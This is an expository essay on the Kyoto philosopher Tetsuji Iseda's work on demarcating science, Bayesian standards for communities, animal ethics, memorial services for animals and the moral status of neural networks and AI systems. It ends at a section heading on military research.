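# Tetsuji Iseda on AI ethics, moral status and effective altruism in Japan

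## Iseda's career and how he judges scientific claims

Tetsuji Iseda (伊勢田哲治) is a Japanese philosopher of science and ethicist who teaches at Kyoto University. He writes mainly in Japanese, on subjects including pseudoscience, utilitarianism, the treatment of animals, the duties of engineers and the ethics of space exploration. He has written little directly about artificial intelligence, and that writing is scattered. His general views apply to more of the subject, because an argument about AI usually depends on some way of judging experts' claims and some view of whose interests count.

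*Curriculum Vitae of Tetsuji Iseda* lists a BA (1991) and an MA (1993) in philosophy from Kyoto University, both with a specialisation in ethics. Iseda then went to the University of Maryland on a Fulbright scholarship and turned to the history and philosophy of science. His doctoral dissertation (2001) sought a better relationship between epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and the sociology of science. He had been teaching at Nagoya University since October 1999. He moved to Kyoto as an associate professor in 2008 and became a full professor in 2022. His entry in Kyoto University's researcher database, *伊勢田 哲治*, lists him as the leader of a 2025–2029 project on a "socially relevant" philosophy of science (社会派科学哲学).

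His main books on science and reasoning are *Philosophy of Science and Pseudoscience* (2003), *Socialization of Epistemology* (2004), *Training in Philosophical Thinking* (2005) and *Tracing the Origins of the Philosophy of Science* (2018). In ethics he has written *Introduction to Ethics through Animals* (2008), *Thinking in Terms of Ethical Theory* (2012) and *倫理思考トレーニング* ("Training in Ethical Thinking", September 2025). He also co-edited an engineering ethics textbook in 2004. With the physicist Yasushi Suto he wrote *What Does It Mean to Speak of Science?* (2013), whose Japanese subtitle refers to a scientist's complaints to a philosopher.

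### Three terms from ethics

Something has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others owe it consideration. Someone who damages a borrowed bicycle wrongs its owner, not the bicycle, because a bicycle, unlike a person, has no moral status.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone's equally. A utilitarian judges any policy by how much good and harm it does.

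The two-level theory comes from the English philosopher R. M. Hare. He thought that people should follow sound moral intuitions in daily life, such as the intuition that promises should be kept, because a person who recalculates the consequences every time will make mistakes and tend to favour themselves. He reserved utilitarian reasoning for a second, more reflective level, where people use it to choose and correct their everyday intuitions. Iseda translated two chapters of Hare's *Moral Thinking* for the 1994 Japanese edition, and in 2008 he published a revision of the theory under the name "unsettled-domain utilitarianism".

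### The demarcation problem

The demarcation problem is how to tell science from pseudoscience. Karl Popper gave the best-known answer, which is that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* (Bárdos and Tuboly, 2025) presents this view, called falsificationism, together with early critics such as Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos.

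As a test of science, falsifiability is both too lenient and too strict. Astrology passes because astrologers make many predictions that anyone can check, and plenty of them have failed. Good scientists often keep a theory that an observation seems to refute. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan attacked the whole search for a test that separates science from everything else. He thought the things we call science were too varied for any one set of conditions to pick out, and he wanted philosophers to ask instead which claims have good evidence behind them.

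Iseda has worked on how to demarcate science for more than twenty years. After the 2003 book, he wrote an invited paper in 2019 on how to frame the problem, reusing the title of a 2010 conference talk, and a short piece in 2022 on the reproducibility crisis. *質的研究と境界設定問題（メモ）* ("Qualitative Research and the Demarcation Problem"), a memo for a March 2007 talk to a research group on qualitative psychology, sets out his answer compactly. He begins by asking why anyone would want to draw the boundary. They may want to describe a distinction that people already make, or to separate better from worse. "Better" can mean closer to truth and justification, or it can mean ethically, aesthetically or politically preferable. Iseda thinks the demarcation of science concerns truth and justification. The distinction is worth having, in his view, because the word "scientific" carries that kind of approval.

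He then proposes to tell science from pseudoscience without drawing a line between them. There can be clear cases on either side of a vague border. He treats the distinction as an overall judgment that no single test can settle. He also applies a principle from ethics, that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. It follows that nobody can demand that a field use a method its subject matter rules out.

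Together, these points give Iseda a rough criterion. He holds that there is strong reason to regard a field as pseudoscientific if its researchers deliberately don't use a better method for answering their question and, as a result, reach conclusions far from those the better method would have given them. Unlike Popper, who looked at the logical form of a theory, Iseda looks at how researchers behave, given their question and the tools available to them. The same practice can therefore be respectable in one century and disreputable in the next.

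Iseda works through the example of qualitative research, which uses interviews, observation and the close study of single cases, with little or no statistics. Critics often call it unscientific. He divides it according to what the researcher wants to know.

- Some researchers are after a general structure or a statistical pattern, and avoid collecting proper numerical data because it is tiresome or expensive. By his criterion this use is suspect, since a better method is there for the taking.
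- Others want the same kind of pattern but cannot get the numbers. His example is a topic that one would study today with a questionnaire, but as it stood a thousand years ago. No one can fault the historian for failing to send out the forms.
- Others again want to understand one case in depth as a matter of objective cause and effect, for instance how a particular person became an alcoholic.
- Finally there are those who want to know how the world looks to some person or culture. This is something we want to know, and no suitable quantitative method exists for it. Here, Iseda concludes, qualitative work *is* the scientific method.

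He marks the cases in between with only a question mark. The technique may be identical in all four cases, yet his verdicts differ, so he could not have reached them by judging the technique alone.

One difficulty with this approach is that an overall judgment is hard to use when someone, such as a court or school board, needs a ruling, and two careful people can weigh the same considerations differently. The criterion also assumes that we can already tell which method is better and roughly what it would have shown, which fringe fields and their critics often dispute. Practitioners can also avoid the criterion by changing the question. For example, an astrologer who stops predicting events and claims only to explore what life means to the client moves into the most protected of the four categories.

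The reproducibility crisis challenges another part of the criterion, the word "deliberately". Hiraishi and Nakamura (2022), in *心理学における再現性危機の10年* ("Ten Years of the Replicability Crisis in Psychology"), trace the crisis to a study of psi, or extrasensory powers, that Daryl Bem published in a prestigious social psychology journal. They analyse the crisis partly through "researcher's degrees of freedom", the many small choices about data and analysis that can make noise look like a finding. Iseda used the crisis as a case study for demarcation in a talk in Seoul in July 2019 and then in his department's journal, *科学哲学科学史研究 第16号* (2022). The journal published the piece as a research note, a category for original ideas that still need work and on which the author wants comments.

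Most of the 2007 criterion fits social psychology before the reforms uncomfortably well. Better methods existed, such as larger samples and analysis plans fixed in advance, but many laboratories didn't use them, and repeat studies often failed to find the published effects. The criterion's requirement of intent is harder to meet, because many of these researchers sincerely thought their practice was sound. Removing the word "deliberately" would put a good part of a university discipline in the same category as astrology, but keeping it exempts a sincere healer who has never heard of controlled trials. Iseda's insistence on overall judgment offers a way out, because it allows a field's response to failure to count as well. Psychologists made drastic and systematic changes to their research practices, as Hiraishi and Nakamura describe, while astrologers have done nothing comparable.

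Even a perfect criterion for identifying pseudoscience would miss some abuses of science. An article from the Japanese Psychological Association (2026) distinguishes pseudoscience presented as psychology from the misapplication of correct psychological findings. Misapplication is harder to spot because it involves no bad theory, and it can do as much damage.

### Bayesianism as a standard for communities

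If no litmus test exists, the overall judgment needs another guide, and Iseda proposes Bayesianism, the view that beliefs come in degrees, which evidence should change by the rules of probability. His interest in it goes back to his student days, when he wrote a seminar paper on Bayes's theorem, dated December 1995 in *Writings in English*, a list on his website. In June 2011 he gave a talk in Taipei titled "Meta-Bayesian approach to the demarcation problem".

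The rule itself is short. Write P(H) for how probable one thinks a hypothesis H before seeing some evidence E, and P(H | E) for how probable one should think it afterwards. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how probable it was overall. The same rule is easier to use with odds. One multiplies the odds one gave the hypothesis beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is P(E | H) divided by the probability of the same evidence if H is false.

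Suppose, in an example that is not Iseda's, that a forecaster predicts AI systems will be able to run a research laboratory without human help within five years. Aiko gives this a probability of 60 percent and Ben gives it 10 percent. Then an AI system completes a month-long research project alone. Both agree that such a result had an 80 percent chance of occurring by now if the forecast is right and a 20 percent chance if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Aiko's odds rise from 1.5 to 6, a probability of about 86 percent, and Ben's rise from 1/9 to 4/9, about 31 percent. The evidence raises both estimates but leaves them slightly further apart. A second independent result of the same strength takes them to 96 and 64 percent, and a third to 99 and 88 percent.

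Suppose instead that the news had been a company's press release, which was only 1.25 times as likely to appear if the forecast was right as if it was wrong. Aiko would have moved from 60 to 65 percent and Ben from 10 to 12. Neither should make much of such evidence, because it does little to distinguish between the two possibilities.

In *Bayesianism as a Set of Meta-criteria and Its Social Application*, Iseda (2015) applies this idea to whole institutions. He uses Bayesianism as a set of "meta-criteria", standards for judging scientists' methods, and does not ask scientists to calculate probabilities themselves. A method or institution is good if it simulates Bayesian updating, shifting beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule would. Other things being equal, the better of two such methods has more discriminatory power, as measured by the likelihood ratio. This approach applies Hare's two-level moral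 theory, which Iseda lists among the paper's keywords, to science. Researchers follow the ordinary rules of their field from day to day, and Bayesian reasoning guides decisions about which rules to keep.

The paper, which also lists "mutual checking" as a keyword, applies these standards to diversity in science and looks for the conditions under which diversity helps a community to know more. The example of Aiko and Ben suggests one such condition. Their second and third results counted in full only because they were independent. If all three had come from one laboratory with one flawed test, it would have been a mistake to treat them as three pieces of evidence. A community whose members all work in the same way is prone to this mistake.

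A critic of Bayesianism will ask where Aiko's 60 percent and Ben's 10 percent came from. With enough shared evidence, the starting points matter less and less, though not for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, surprising evidence significantly raises belief in a hypothesis unless that belief starts at zero. I think disagreement over the likelihoods is a worse problem, and the one that causes trouble in arguments about AI.

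If Ben thinks the result of a month-long project is no evidence about running a laboratory, his ratio is 1, and no number of such results will change his mind. Mutual checking can reveal that disagreement, but the rule alone cannot settle it.

Iseda later examines the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its authors attach words of confidence and likelihood to their main conclusions, and the likelihood words have numerical meanings. For example, "virtually certain" means 99–100 percent. Iseda (2023), in *IPCC報告書における主観的確率の使用と半透明ボックス化* ("The Use of Subjective Probability in the IPCC Reports and Translucent-Boxing"), finds this interesting because the scientists seem to be consciously expressing subjective probabilities, their own degrees of belief. They do so partly because they are writing for non-experts. He calls the role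 of such language "translucent-boxing", a play on "black-boxing", the sociologists' term for treating a result as settled and hiding how it was reached. A translucent box would let an outsider see how sure the experts are without following every step. He ends with proposals for improving the IPCC's wording.

Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, disputes the Bayesian reading of these numbers. The IPCC calculates its likelihoods with both Bayesian and frequentist statistics (frequentists treat probability as long-run frequency). Dethier concludes that the figures express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, as scored by some method. If that is right, a reader who takes "99 percent" as the scientists' degree of belief and puts it into Bayes' rule makes an error. The objection weakens Iseda's description of current practice more than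 it weakens his proposals. Non-experts still need to know how sure the experts are, and Dethier's account gives the IPCC a reason to tell them more plainly.

### Critical thinking and its limits

Iseda has spent much of his career teaching critical thinking, which means examining the grounds of a claim before accepting or rejecting it. He co-edited a workbook that applies it to science and technology (2013), and Kyoto University lists him as teaching a course on the same subject every academic year from 2022 to 2025. His books include *Training in Philosophical Thinking* (2005) and *Training in Ethical Thinking* (2025), both published by Chikuma Shobō.

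He presents critical thinking as something people do together. His July 2008 talk was titled "Critical thinking as joint work and the 'principle of charity'", and in March 2026 he spoke at Nagoya on techniques of "cooperative critical discussion". The principle of charity asks a critic to read an argument in its most reasonable form before attacking it. If someone claims that "AI will take all the jobs", a charitable critic assumes the speaker probably means a great many jobs and looks at the evidence for that. Refuting the literal claim would be quicker but would teach nobody anything. The risk of charity is that the critic ends up debating a better argument than the one the speaker holds.

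Doubt also needs a stopping point, because a person who demands grounds for every claim, and then grounds for those grounds, will never finish. In March 2014, Iseda gave a talk at a forum on university teaching about whether critical thinking is really a good thing. That November, he spoke on "the irrationality of unlimited critical thinking" at the Philosophy of Science Society's meeting. Contextualism, which he lists as a research interest in Kyoto University's *Iseda, Tetuji*, offers a principled place to stop. Contextualists hold that the standard for knowing something varies with the conversation. A traveller on a station platform can know from the timetable that the train leaves at nine, even though the possibility that the whole world is a dream would be a fair objection in a philosophy seminar.

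Iseda expresses a similar idea about keeping conversations apart with what he calls the "division of contexts" (文脈の分業), a division of labour between different kinds of discussion. He used the phrase in a talk on the philosophy of risk in September 2005. In November 2019, at a Japan Ethological Society round table on the online outrage that public talks on behavioural ecology can provoke, he argued that such a division is needed. When a biologist explains why killing the young of rivals can spread a male animal's genes, for example, some of the audience may hear a defence of killing. Explaining and justifying are judged by different standards, and both discussions go better when participants know which one they are having.

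Such fences can also shield people from questions they ought to face. An engineer may dismiss a moral objection as belonging to another discussion, which may never take place. The title of Iseda's February 2020 talk, "Is having no fences only a good thing?", implies that openness also has merits.

### Experts on facts and on values

The division matters most when experts advise the public. Iseda's Bayesianism gives a reason to defer to experts on questions of fact, based more on their institutions than on their titles. A community deserves more trust than a brilliant individual whom nobody checks if its methods separate true hypotheses from false ones and its members check one another.

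In October 2014, Iseda gave a talk at the Japanese Society for Ethics, in a session on the ethics of risk, titled "Are experts also experts on values? Toward an ethics of endpoints". An endpoint, in risk assessment, is the outcome that the assessors choose to measure. Toxicologists can estimate how many deaths a chemical will cause, but counting deaths gives the loss of a child and of a ninety-year-old equal weight, while counting lost years of life gives the child's death more. Knowledge of toxicology does not settle which to count. The question in the talk's title depends on a distinction Iseda makes in the 2007 memo between norms of truth and justification and ethical and political norms. He treats whether qualitative research *should* aim at being science as an ethical and political question. A methodologist can explain what would make the research scientific, but has no special authority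 over whether it should be.

Iseda thinks people can reason about values, which he does not see as mere matters of taste. In April 2017 he gave a talk on "discussing values rationally", about how to debate the Thirty Meter Telescope, which astronomers wanted to build on a Hawaiian mountain that many Native Hawaiians hold sacred. Better astronomy could not have resolved that dispute, but Iseda thought the two sides could still reason about it.

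## Animals, neural networks and who counts morally

Iseda regards the argument over animals as a model of how to reason about values. In his 2008 textbook, *動物からの倫理学入門* ("Introduction to Ethics through Animals"), he uses it to introduce ethics as a whole. *動物福祉と供養の倫理* ("Animal Welfare and the Ethics of Memorial Services"; Iseda 2016) gives a shorter version for people who work with laboratory animals.

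Iseda first separates three things that outsiders tend to confuse. Animal welfare is a reform effort, led largely by researchers and the livestock industry, that accepts the use of animals but tries to reduce their suffering. The animal rights movement wants to abolish most animal experiments and factory farming. Animal liberation theory is the philosophy behind that movement, and its best-known proponents are Peter Singer and Tom Regan. Singer is a utilitarian who counts a being's interests by whether its wishes are fulfilled. Regan thinks we have a duty to respect any "subject of a life", meaning any being with beliefs, desires, memories and a character, including most mammals.

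### The argument from marginal cases

Both philosophers rely on a rule that Iseda calls universalizability, a central idea in Hare's ethics. Someone who makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every case that doesn't differ in a morally important way. If an opposition politician says that a prime minister must resign over a gaffe, she must say the same when a prime minister from her own party makes that gaffe. Iseda thinks that if she won't, her first statement wasn't a moral judgment.

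With that rule, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every human being has a basic claim not to be harmed, including infants, people with dementia and people with severe mental disabilities.
2. Moral judgments must be universalizable, so double standards are out.
3. Many animals feel pleasure and pain, so people can harm them.
4. Whatever ability someone names to set humans apart, some humans have it to no greater degree than a dog does.
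5. Anyone who protects those humans and not the dog must therefore find some other difference, or else hold a double standard.

The humans in the fourth premise are the "marginal cases". Infants can't speak or understand promises, so the premise defeats both the most common reply, that animals can't speak, and a more sophisticated one, that morality is a kind of agreement and binds us only towards those who understand promises.

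A second reply is that "speciesism" is a bad analogy with racism because species are biologically real and races are not. Iseda answers that this uses a genetic difference to justify treating beings differently. Among humans we call that genetic discrimination, and a racist could appeal to the genes for skin colour in the same way. A third reply is that the argument is impractical because society depends on using animals. Iseda points out that slave owners could have said the same about slavery two hundred years ago.

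The rule against double standards requires us to treat the infant and the dog alike, but someone could comply by lowering the infant's protection rather than raising the dog's. 池田 (2017), in *反種差別主義 VS 種の合理的配慮*, summarises Singer's position as including a similar conclusion, that killing a human born with a severe cognitive disability is no worse than killing some of the higher animals if the human's mental abilities are no greater. Many people would sooner give up a premise than accept that. Kubota, in *動物倫理と広く共有された道徳的信念* ("Animal Ethics and Widely Shared Moral Beliefs"), worries that denying any priority to humans makes the whole case for animals hard to accept. Kubota turns instead to Tzachi Zamir, who starts from beliefs people already hold, such as that it is wrong to hurt an animal for no reason.

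Iseda's own account leaves room for another reply. He notes that a person who says "I must look after you because of our special relationship" can consistently deny owing the same to a stranger. A defender of human priority could claim that all humans have such a relationship with one another, but a racist could make the same claim about members of one race.

Iseda concluded in 2016 that people who grant basic rights to every human and reject double standards can hardly avoid granting animals something like a right not to be harmed. He had been less definite a year earlier in a manga introduction to animal ethics, drawn by Natsutaka. Asano's (2016) review describes the manga's hero as a high-school student who investigates cases about pets, zoos, whaling and experiments. In the last chapter, the student announces that human rights are a made-up convention with no foundation, and nobody agrees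 with him.

Iseda's commentary then lists six options:

- insist without explanation that only humans have rights
- find a trait that all humans have and animals lack
- name such a trait and accept that some humans have no rights
- give equal rights to the animals that share the trait
- give animals a lower grade of right
- drop rights and be a utilitarian

After weighing them, Iseda remarks that the student may not be so wrong. Asano takes this to mean that Iseda accepts human rights as an established convention and doubts only that they exist in nature.

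Asano also argues that Iseda can't stop at animal welfare. If less pain is better, no pain is best, and welfare standards include a freedom to behave normally, which a dead animal doesn't have. So anyone concerned about animals' welfare should also be concerned about their lives. Iseda reports Singer's answer, which is that many animals have no concept of a future, so they can't wish to go on living, and a painless death frustrates no wish of theirs. But this answer assumes that interests depend on wishes, and someone who thinks a hen is better off alive and scratching about will not accept it.

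### Why the argument persuades some people and not others

Iseda has given this argument in many lectures, and his impression, for which he has no statistics, is that Japanese audiences mostly don't find it persuasive. In 2008 he gave a talk titled "Why Do Japanese not Take Animal Rights Seriously?", which appears in his list of papers on Japan's early animal protection movement. A 2009 paper on the same list is about whether animal liberation can become a new moral intuition, which matters to anyone who holds the two-level theory.

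In 2011 he published a paper with the opposite question in its title, why animal rights *are* persuasive. Kyoto University's database lists its subtitle as an attempt at "ethical attributor contextualism" (倫理的帰属者文脈主義). The name suggests applying contextualism about knowledge to ethics, so that the standards for ascribing moral status depend on the speaker's context.

The paper's title doesn't show how Iseda develops the idea, but it could explain the argument's force, because the argument could persuade people by changing the context. At dinner, the remark "pigs have no rights" may meet the standards everyone at the table is using. If a guest then asks about infants, the speaker needs a reason that holds up in comparison with every human being, and the original remark no longer meets the standard.

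The explanation implies that if the diners were right by their own standards, the slave owner may have been right by his, which Iseda plainly doesn't want to say. A contextualist could reply that which standards people ought to use is a separate question. Universalizability might help answer it, since someone who invokes strict standards for humans has little excuse for relaxing them for pigs.

### Gratitude and memorial services

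Japanese listeners who find the argument alien could reject its premises, but Iseda thinks they would lose a lot by doing so. Basic human rights are absolute rights of the Western kind, so rejecting such rights altogether undermines democracy. Rejecting universalizability would mean giving up one of the few tools anyone has for thinking a moral question through. He proposes instead to build an animal ethics that Japanese people find convincing and that Westerners can respect.

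Iseda starts with the memorial service for animals (動物供養). Industries that use animals hold such services all over Japan, and so does almost every institution that experiments on animals, including national universities, which one would expect to avoid religious ceremonies. Nagoya Gakuin, a Christian university, holds a service of thanks for laboratory animals, although in Christian doctrine animals have no souls. People also hold services for plants, worn-out needles and old dolls. According to Iseda, the recipients all lost their lives, or ended up discarded, in being useful to humans.

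From this he derives a "relational ethics", in which a duty comes from one's relationship to a particular other. His model is the ethics of care, where a parent has duties to a child because the child depends on the parent. In the ethics of memorial services, a person who has benefited from another's sacrifice has a duty to repay it, whether or not the other intended the sacrifice. "Gratitude" doesn't quite describe the feeling, because it would be odd for a robber to feel grateful to his victim, so Iseda borrows a distinction from a memorial service at the University of Guelph in Canada, whose organisers spoke of "gratefulness" towards those they had to sacrifice.

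The feeling can change what people do. At a 2014 service at Akita University, the speaker promised to use fewer animals, look for alternatives and reduce pain. Iseda adds that not wasting a sacrifice means finishing and publishing the research, an idea he rarely finds in Western animal welfare. But the services can also make it easier for people not to change. In a 1999 survey that Iseda cites, 70 percent of researchers and students who did animal experiments felt guilt or reluctance, and 41 percent of those dealt with it through memorial services. One critic, Ikuo Nakamura, sees the services as a psychological device that frees businesses to carry on as before.

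It would be wrong to describe Iseda as only reconstructing a tradition, because he proposes this ethics and wants it to guide welfare policy. But he doesn't endorse it as it stands. He sets five conditions that a minority culture's ethics must meet to deserve a place beside the mainstream. It must

- respect basic interests such as human rights
- be reconcilable with the important interests of other cultures
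- matter deeply to its own culture
- do more than suit the dominant group
- have a worked-out theory

He thinks memorial services clearly meet the third condition but don't yet meet the fifth. They fail the first or second if people take thanking an animal to justify any use of it, and the fourth if they serve mainly to relieve guilt. He ends by asking laboratory workers whether any of this makes sense to them, and concedes that his inquiry is pointless if they see no problem to solve.

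Iseda acknowledges that a relational ethics also has a structural weakness. It can leave strangers without protection, whereas human rights protect people regardless of their relationship to us. A wild bird that nobody has used, for example, has made no sacrifice and so is owed no repayment. Iseda suggests following defenders of the ethics of care, who have extended care to strangers or combined it with ordinary rights.

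He developed the theme in a 2018 chapter for a book on meat-eating and a June 2019 talk on gratitude for animals' sacrifices. *Japanese Animal Ethics and Whaling* (Iseda, 2021) appeared in *World Whaling*, a collection edited by Kishigami (2021). Whaling is a hard case when judged by the conditions of 2016. Using every part of a whale to repay its sacrifice does not answer a critic who thinks nobody had the right to kill it.

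### Can a neural network be happy?

Iseda comes closest to the moral status of machines in a 2003 chapter titled *ニューラルネットワークは幸せになれるか?* ("Can neural networks be happy?"), with a subtitle about the ethical implications of connectionism and eliminativism. The chapter is on pages 178 to 202 of *心の科学と哲学*, a volume on connectionism co-edited by Kazuhisa Todayama. No summary or review of it has turned up, and the title does not reveal his answer. The next few paragraphs lay out the problem, but the reasoning in them is not his.

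Connectionism is the view that the mind works like a network of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network learns by adjusting its weights. The rival view, dominant in early AI research, is that the mind works more like a program that manipulates sentence-like symbols.

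Eliminativism is the view that everyday mental terms such as "belief" name nothing real. Its defenders expect neuroscientists to discard beliefs and desires, as chemists discarded phlogiston. In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon used an experiment to link eliminativism to neural networks. They trained a small network to judge sixteen statements true or false, including that dogs have fur. The same weights stored all sixteen, and a second network trained on those statements plus one more had different weights throughout. No part of either network was identifiable as the belief that dogs have fur. In everyday psychology, beliefs are separate states, any one of which can cause an action by itself. The philosophers argued that if human memory works like these networks, no such states exist.

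Eliminativism would be a serious problem for some theories of welfare. On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, so if eliminativism is true and no one has desires, no one has welfare. Singer's case for animals rests on wishes and Regan's on beliefs and desires, so both would lose their basis. The title question concerns people as well as machines, because a connectionist thinks that people are neural networks, and if an artificial network can't be happy merely because it is a network, then people can't be happy either.

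There are several ways to avoid this conclusion. One could switch to hedonism, the theory that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Eliminativists mainly reject states with content, such as believing *that* it will rain, and a toothache has no obvious content of that kind. One could also keep the desire theory but define "desire" as whatever pattern in the network steers behaviour towards a goal. That would preserve human welfare, but it might mean that a chess program has welfare too. Or one could argue that eliminativism must be false because people obviously do want things.

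The choice between these views matters a great deal for machines. A hedonist has to find out whether a system feels anything, while a desire theorist who uses the looser definition only has to find out whether it has goals. That is far easier, and the desire theorist may conclude that very many machines count morally.

In April 2025 Iseda published a chapter on a related problem, *動物の感情は倫理的に重要か* ("Do animal emotions matter ethically?"), in a book about the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Barrett holds that the brain uses learned concepts to construct emotions such as fear from simpler feelings, which can be pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated. If so, an animal without the concept of fear may not feel fear in the strict sense. Here too, only the chapter's title was available. On the hedonist view, the absence of fear in this sense would matter little, because the animal would still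 feel something unpleasant, which is what counts. It would matter more to anyone who bases moral status on having a rich emotional life.

### A system that reports pain

AI developers have begun to treat machine welfare as a practical question. Anthropic announced a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025. That August it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, while saying it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 also leaves the question open. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of moral status, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing and its developers then trained it in how to describe itself.

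Suppose a system reports pain and nobody knows what, if anything, it experiences. Iseda's published views are relevant to this case, though this report's applications of them are not his own.

The argument from marginal cases gives only a conditional answer, because its third premise, that animals feel pain, rests on biology, and the system has no equivalent. If the system does feel pain, "it's only a machine" is no better a reason for ignoring that pain than "it's only an animal". The argument also shows that the ability to report pain can't be what matters morally, since infants lack that ability.

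His Bayesianism helps with the missing premise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the system can feel pain. They think it would be 90 percent likely to produce this report if it can, and 80 percent likely if it can't, because its training text contains so many human complaints. The likelihood ratio is 1.125, so their estimate rises to about 11 percent. A dog's yelp is better evidence, because dogs don't learn to yelp by imitating human descriptions of pain. To learn more about the system, researchers would need evidence that is much more likely if the system feels something than if it doesn't.

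The ethics of memorial services doesn't require knowing what the system feels. People hold services for needles, so they could also hold one for the system when its owners retire it. But the duty is to repay a sacrifice, and a duty that extends to needles can't depend on pain, so it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to stop whatever is prompting the reports.

Philosophers of robotics have developed relational theories of their own. Inonohara (2022), in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* ("Recent Debates on the Moral Status of Robots"), contrasts them with "property" approaches, which look for a trait such as consciousness. Mark Coeckelbergh, the leading relational theorist, points out that we respond to how other people appear and never check whether they have minds. He thinks we should also start from appearances with robots. John Danaher goes further and holds that a robot that behaves in roughly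 the same way as a being with moral status should have that status too. By that test, a system that only prints the word "pain" would fall well short, but one that also flinched, avoided the cause and protected the damaged part might qualify.

David Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins in the encounter with another's face. In a talk on relational moral status, Tachibana (2023) explains that Gunkel asks how we can and should respond to a robot designed to be social. In *ロボット倫理はどこに向かうのか* ("Where Is Robot Ethics Heading?"), Nemura (2023) also denies that being a moral patient, someone to whom others can owe something, depends on any underlying substance. Nemura thinks living and non-living things construct this status as they interact.

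Iseda's relation differs from all of these. It starts from what people have taken from the other party, while Coeckelbergh and Danaher start from how the robot appears or behaves. A silent warehouse robot that nobody finds appealing would do badly on their tests, but it could still be included in a memorial service.

Inonohara's main criticism applies to both kinds of theory. If moral status depends on how we live with robots, and most people treat them as things, it is hard to see on what grounds a relational theorist could object. The difference between what is and what ought to be also matters in the Japanese debate over "techno-animism", the idea that Japanese people readily see a spirit in machines. It is one of the two main points of Takahashi (2025), *「人と人以外との倫理」をめぐって* ("On 'Ethics between Humans and Non-humans'"). A memorial service for a broken robot shows how its owners feel about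 it. Iseda's five conditions are meant to identify when such feelings should guide other people.

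## Utilitarianism and effective altruism

Iseda's version of utilitarianism, unsettled-domain utilitarianism (未確定領域功利主義), is partly an account of when to rely on the moral rules that people inherit along with feelings. According to his CV, he presented the theory at a conference in Lisbon in April 2003, five years before he published it. A Japanese version is in *Thinking in Terms of Ethical Theory* (2012).

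Iseda came to utilitarianism through long study of Hare. Makoto Ikeda, in *佐藤岳詩著『R・M・ヘアの道徳哲学』*, a review of a later book on Hare, names him as one of two scholars who advanced Japanese research on Hare in the 1990s. Hare thought he could derive preference utilitarianism, on which welfare means getting what one prefers, from the logic of moral words and a few plausible premises. Iseda (1996), in *Preference Utilitarianism and Universalizability Thesis*, calls the argument forceful but finds two weak points. Hare doesn't adequately defend his assumption that to know another person's experience is to represent that person's preference. Even someone who grants the assumption can still reject the conclusion, because a small gap remains in the derivation. Iseda therefore can't tell his opponents that logic forces them to be utilitarians, and he needs some other reason to rely on utilitarian reasoning.

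### The problem in Hare

In Hare's theory, people use reflective, or "critical", thinking both to choose the rules they live by and to decide what to do when those rules clash. Iseda thinks many of the standard objections to utilitarianism come from using it to choose the rules.

Critical thinkers choosing a rule about killing might settle on "never kill an innocent person", but they might also settle on "never kill an innocent person unless 2,000,000 people want that person dead". Hare could reply that the second rule is unlikely to produce the most welfare, but he couldn't rule it out, because the choice of rule depends on the welfare calculation. Iseda is a utilitarian himself, but he regards this instability as a fault.

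The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that Hare's theory suits colonial governors, who work out what is best and teach everyone else simpler rules. He also saw a conflict within each person who follows the theory. Yahata (2014), in *倫理学における判断力の問題（4）* ("Problems of Judgment in Ethics (4)"), explains that such a person lives by non-utilitarian rules but holds them for utilitarian reasons. Someone who keeps a promise because promises matter must also believe that this conviction is a useful device. Ando (2025), in *バーナード・ウィリアムズと倫理学理論* ("Bernard Williams and Ethical Theory"), notes that Hare meant to derive his theory without relying on any particular moral intuition. That left him with no fixed intuition to limit which rules the critical thinkers could choose.

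Iseda solves this by dropping the first job, creating new rules. He finds Hare convincing on the need to settle conflicts between rules. But Hare says very little about why anyone has to create new ones, and Iseda asks what is wrong with using the rules we have.

Yahata supports this with the history of bioethics. Doctors and ethicists now rely on four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice. These came out of meetings, political events and a good deal of accident, not from working out which set would produce the most welfare. If people can barely manage utilitarian reasoning about one hard case, they are unlikely to manage it for a whole moral code.

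Hare could say that welfare justifies every rule, at least indirectly. Iseda's change gives this up, which is a drawback for a utilitarian. He accepts the existing rules as given, so his theory is utilitarian only about the cases those rules don't decide.

### What makes a domain unsettled

The settled domain consists of situations that people can handle with existing moral rules. Iseda accepts a rule as long as the great majority of the moral community shares it and it doesn't clash with another. He also accepts existing ways of resolving clashes. For example, most people agree that killing an innocent person is far worse than lying, so having to lie to prevent a murder poses no deep puzzle.

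A situation is unsettled if the existing rules don't resolve it, either because no rule covers it or because two rules clash and people have no agreed way to rank them. New technology often creates such situations. Iseda thinks a utilitarian can always compare the options by their effects on welfare, whereas most other ethical theories give little guidance here.

In Iseda's view, utilitarian reasoning can never override a firm, widely shared intuition that doesn't conflict with another, but it can override one that does when there is no accepted way to rank the two. If intuition settles only part of a problem, he applies utilitarian reasoning to the rest, where simple moral rules also keep some of their force.

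This gives Iseda a better answer than Hare's to the question of when to switch from rules to calculation. Hare thought it depended on how well a person could reason, and that philosophers could say no more about it. Yahata points out that on this view confident people may become radicals and modest people conservatives. The same person may also judge well about brain death and badly about abortion. Iseda instead asks whether a rule covers the problem, which other people can check.

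### An example from military research

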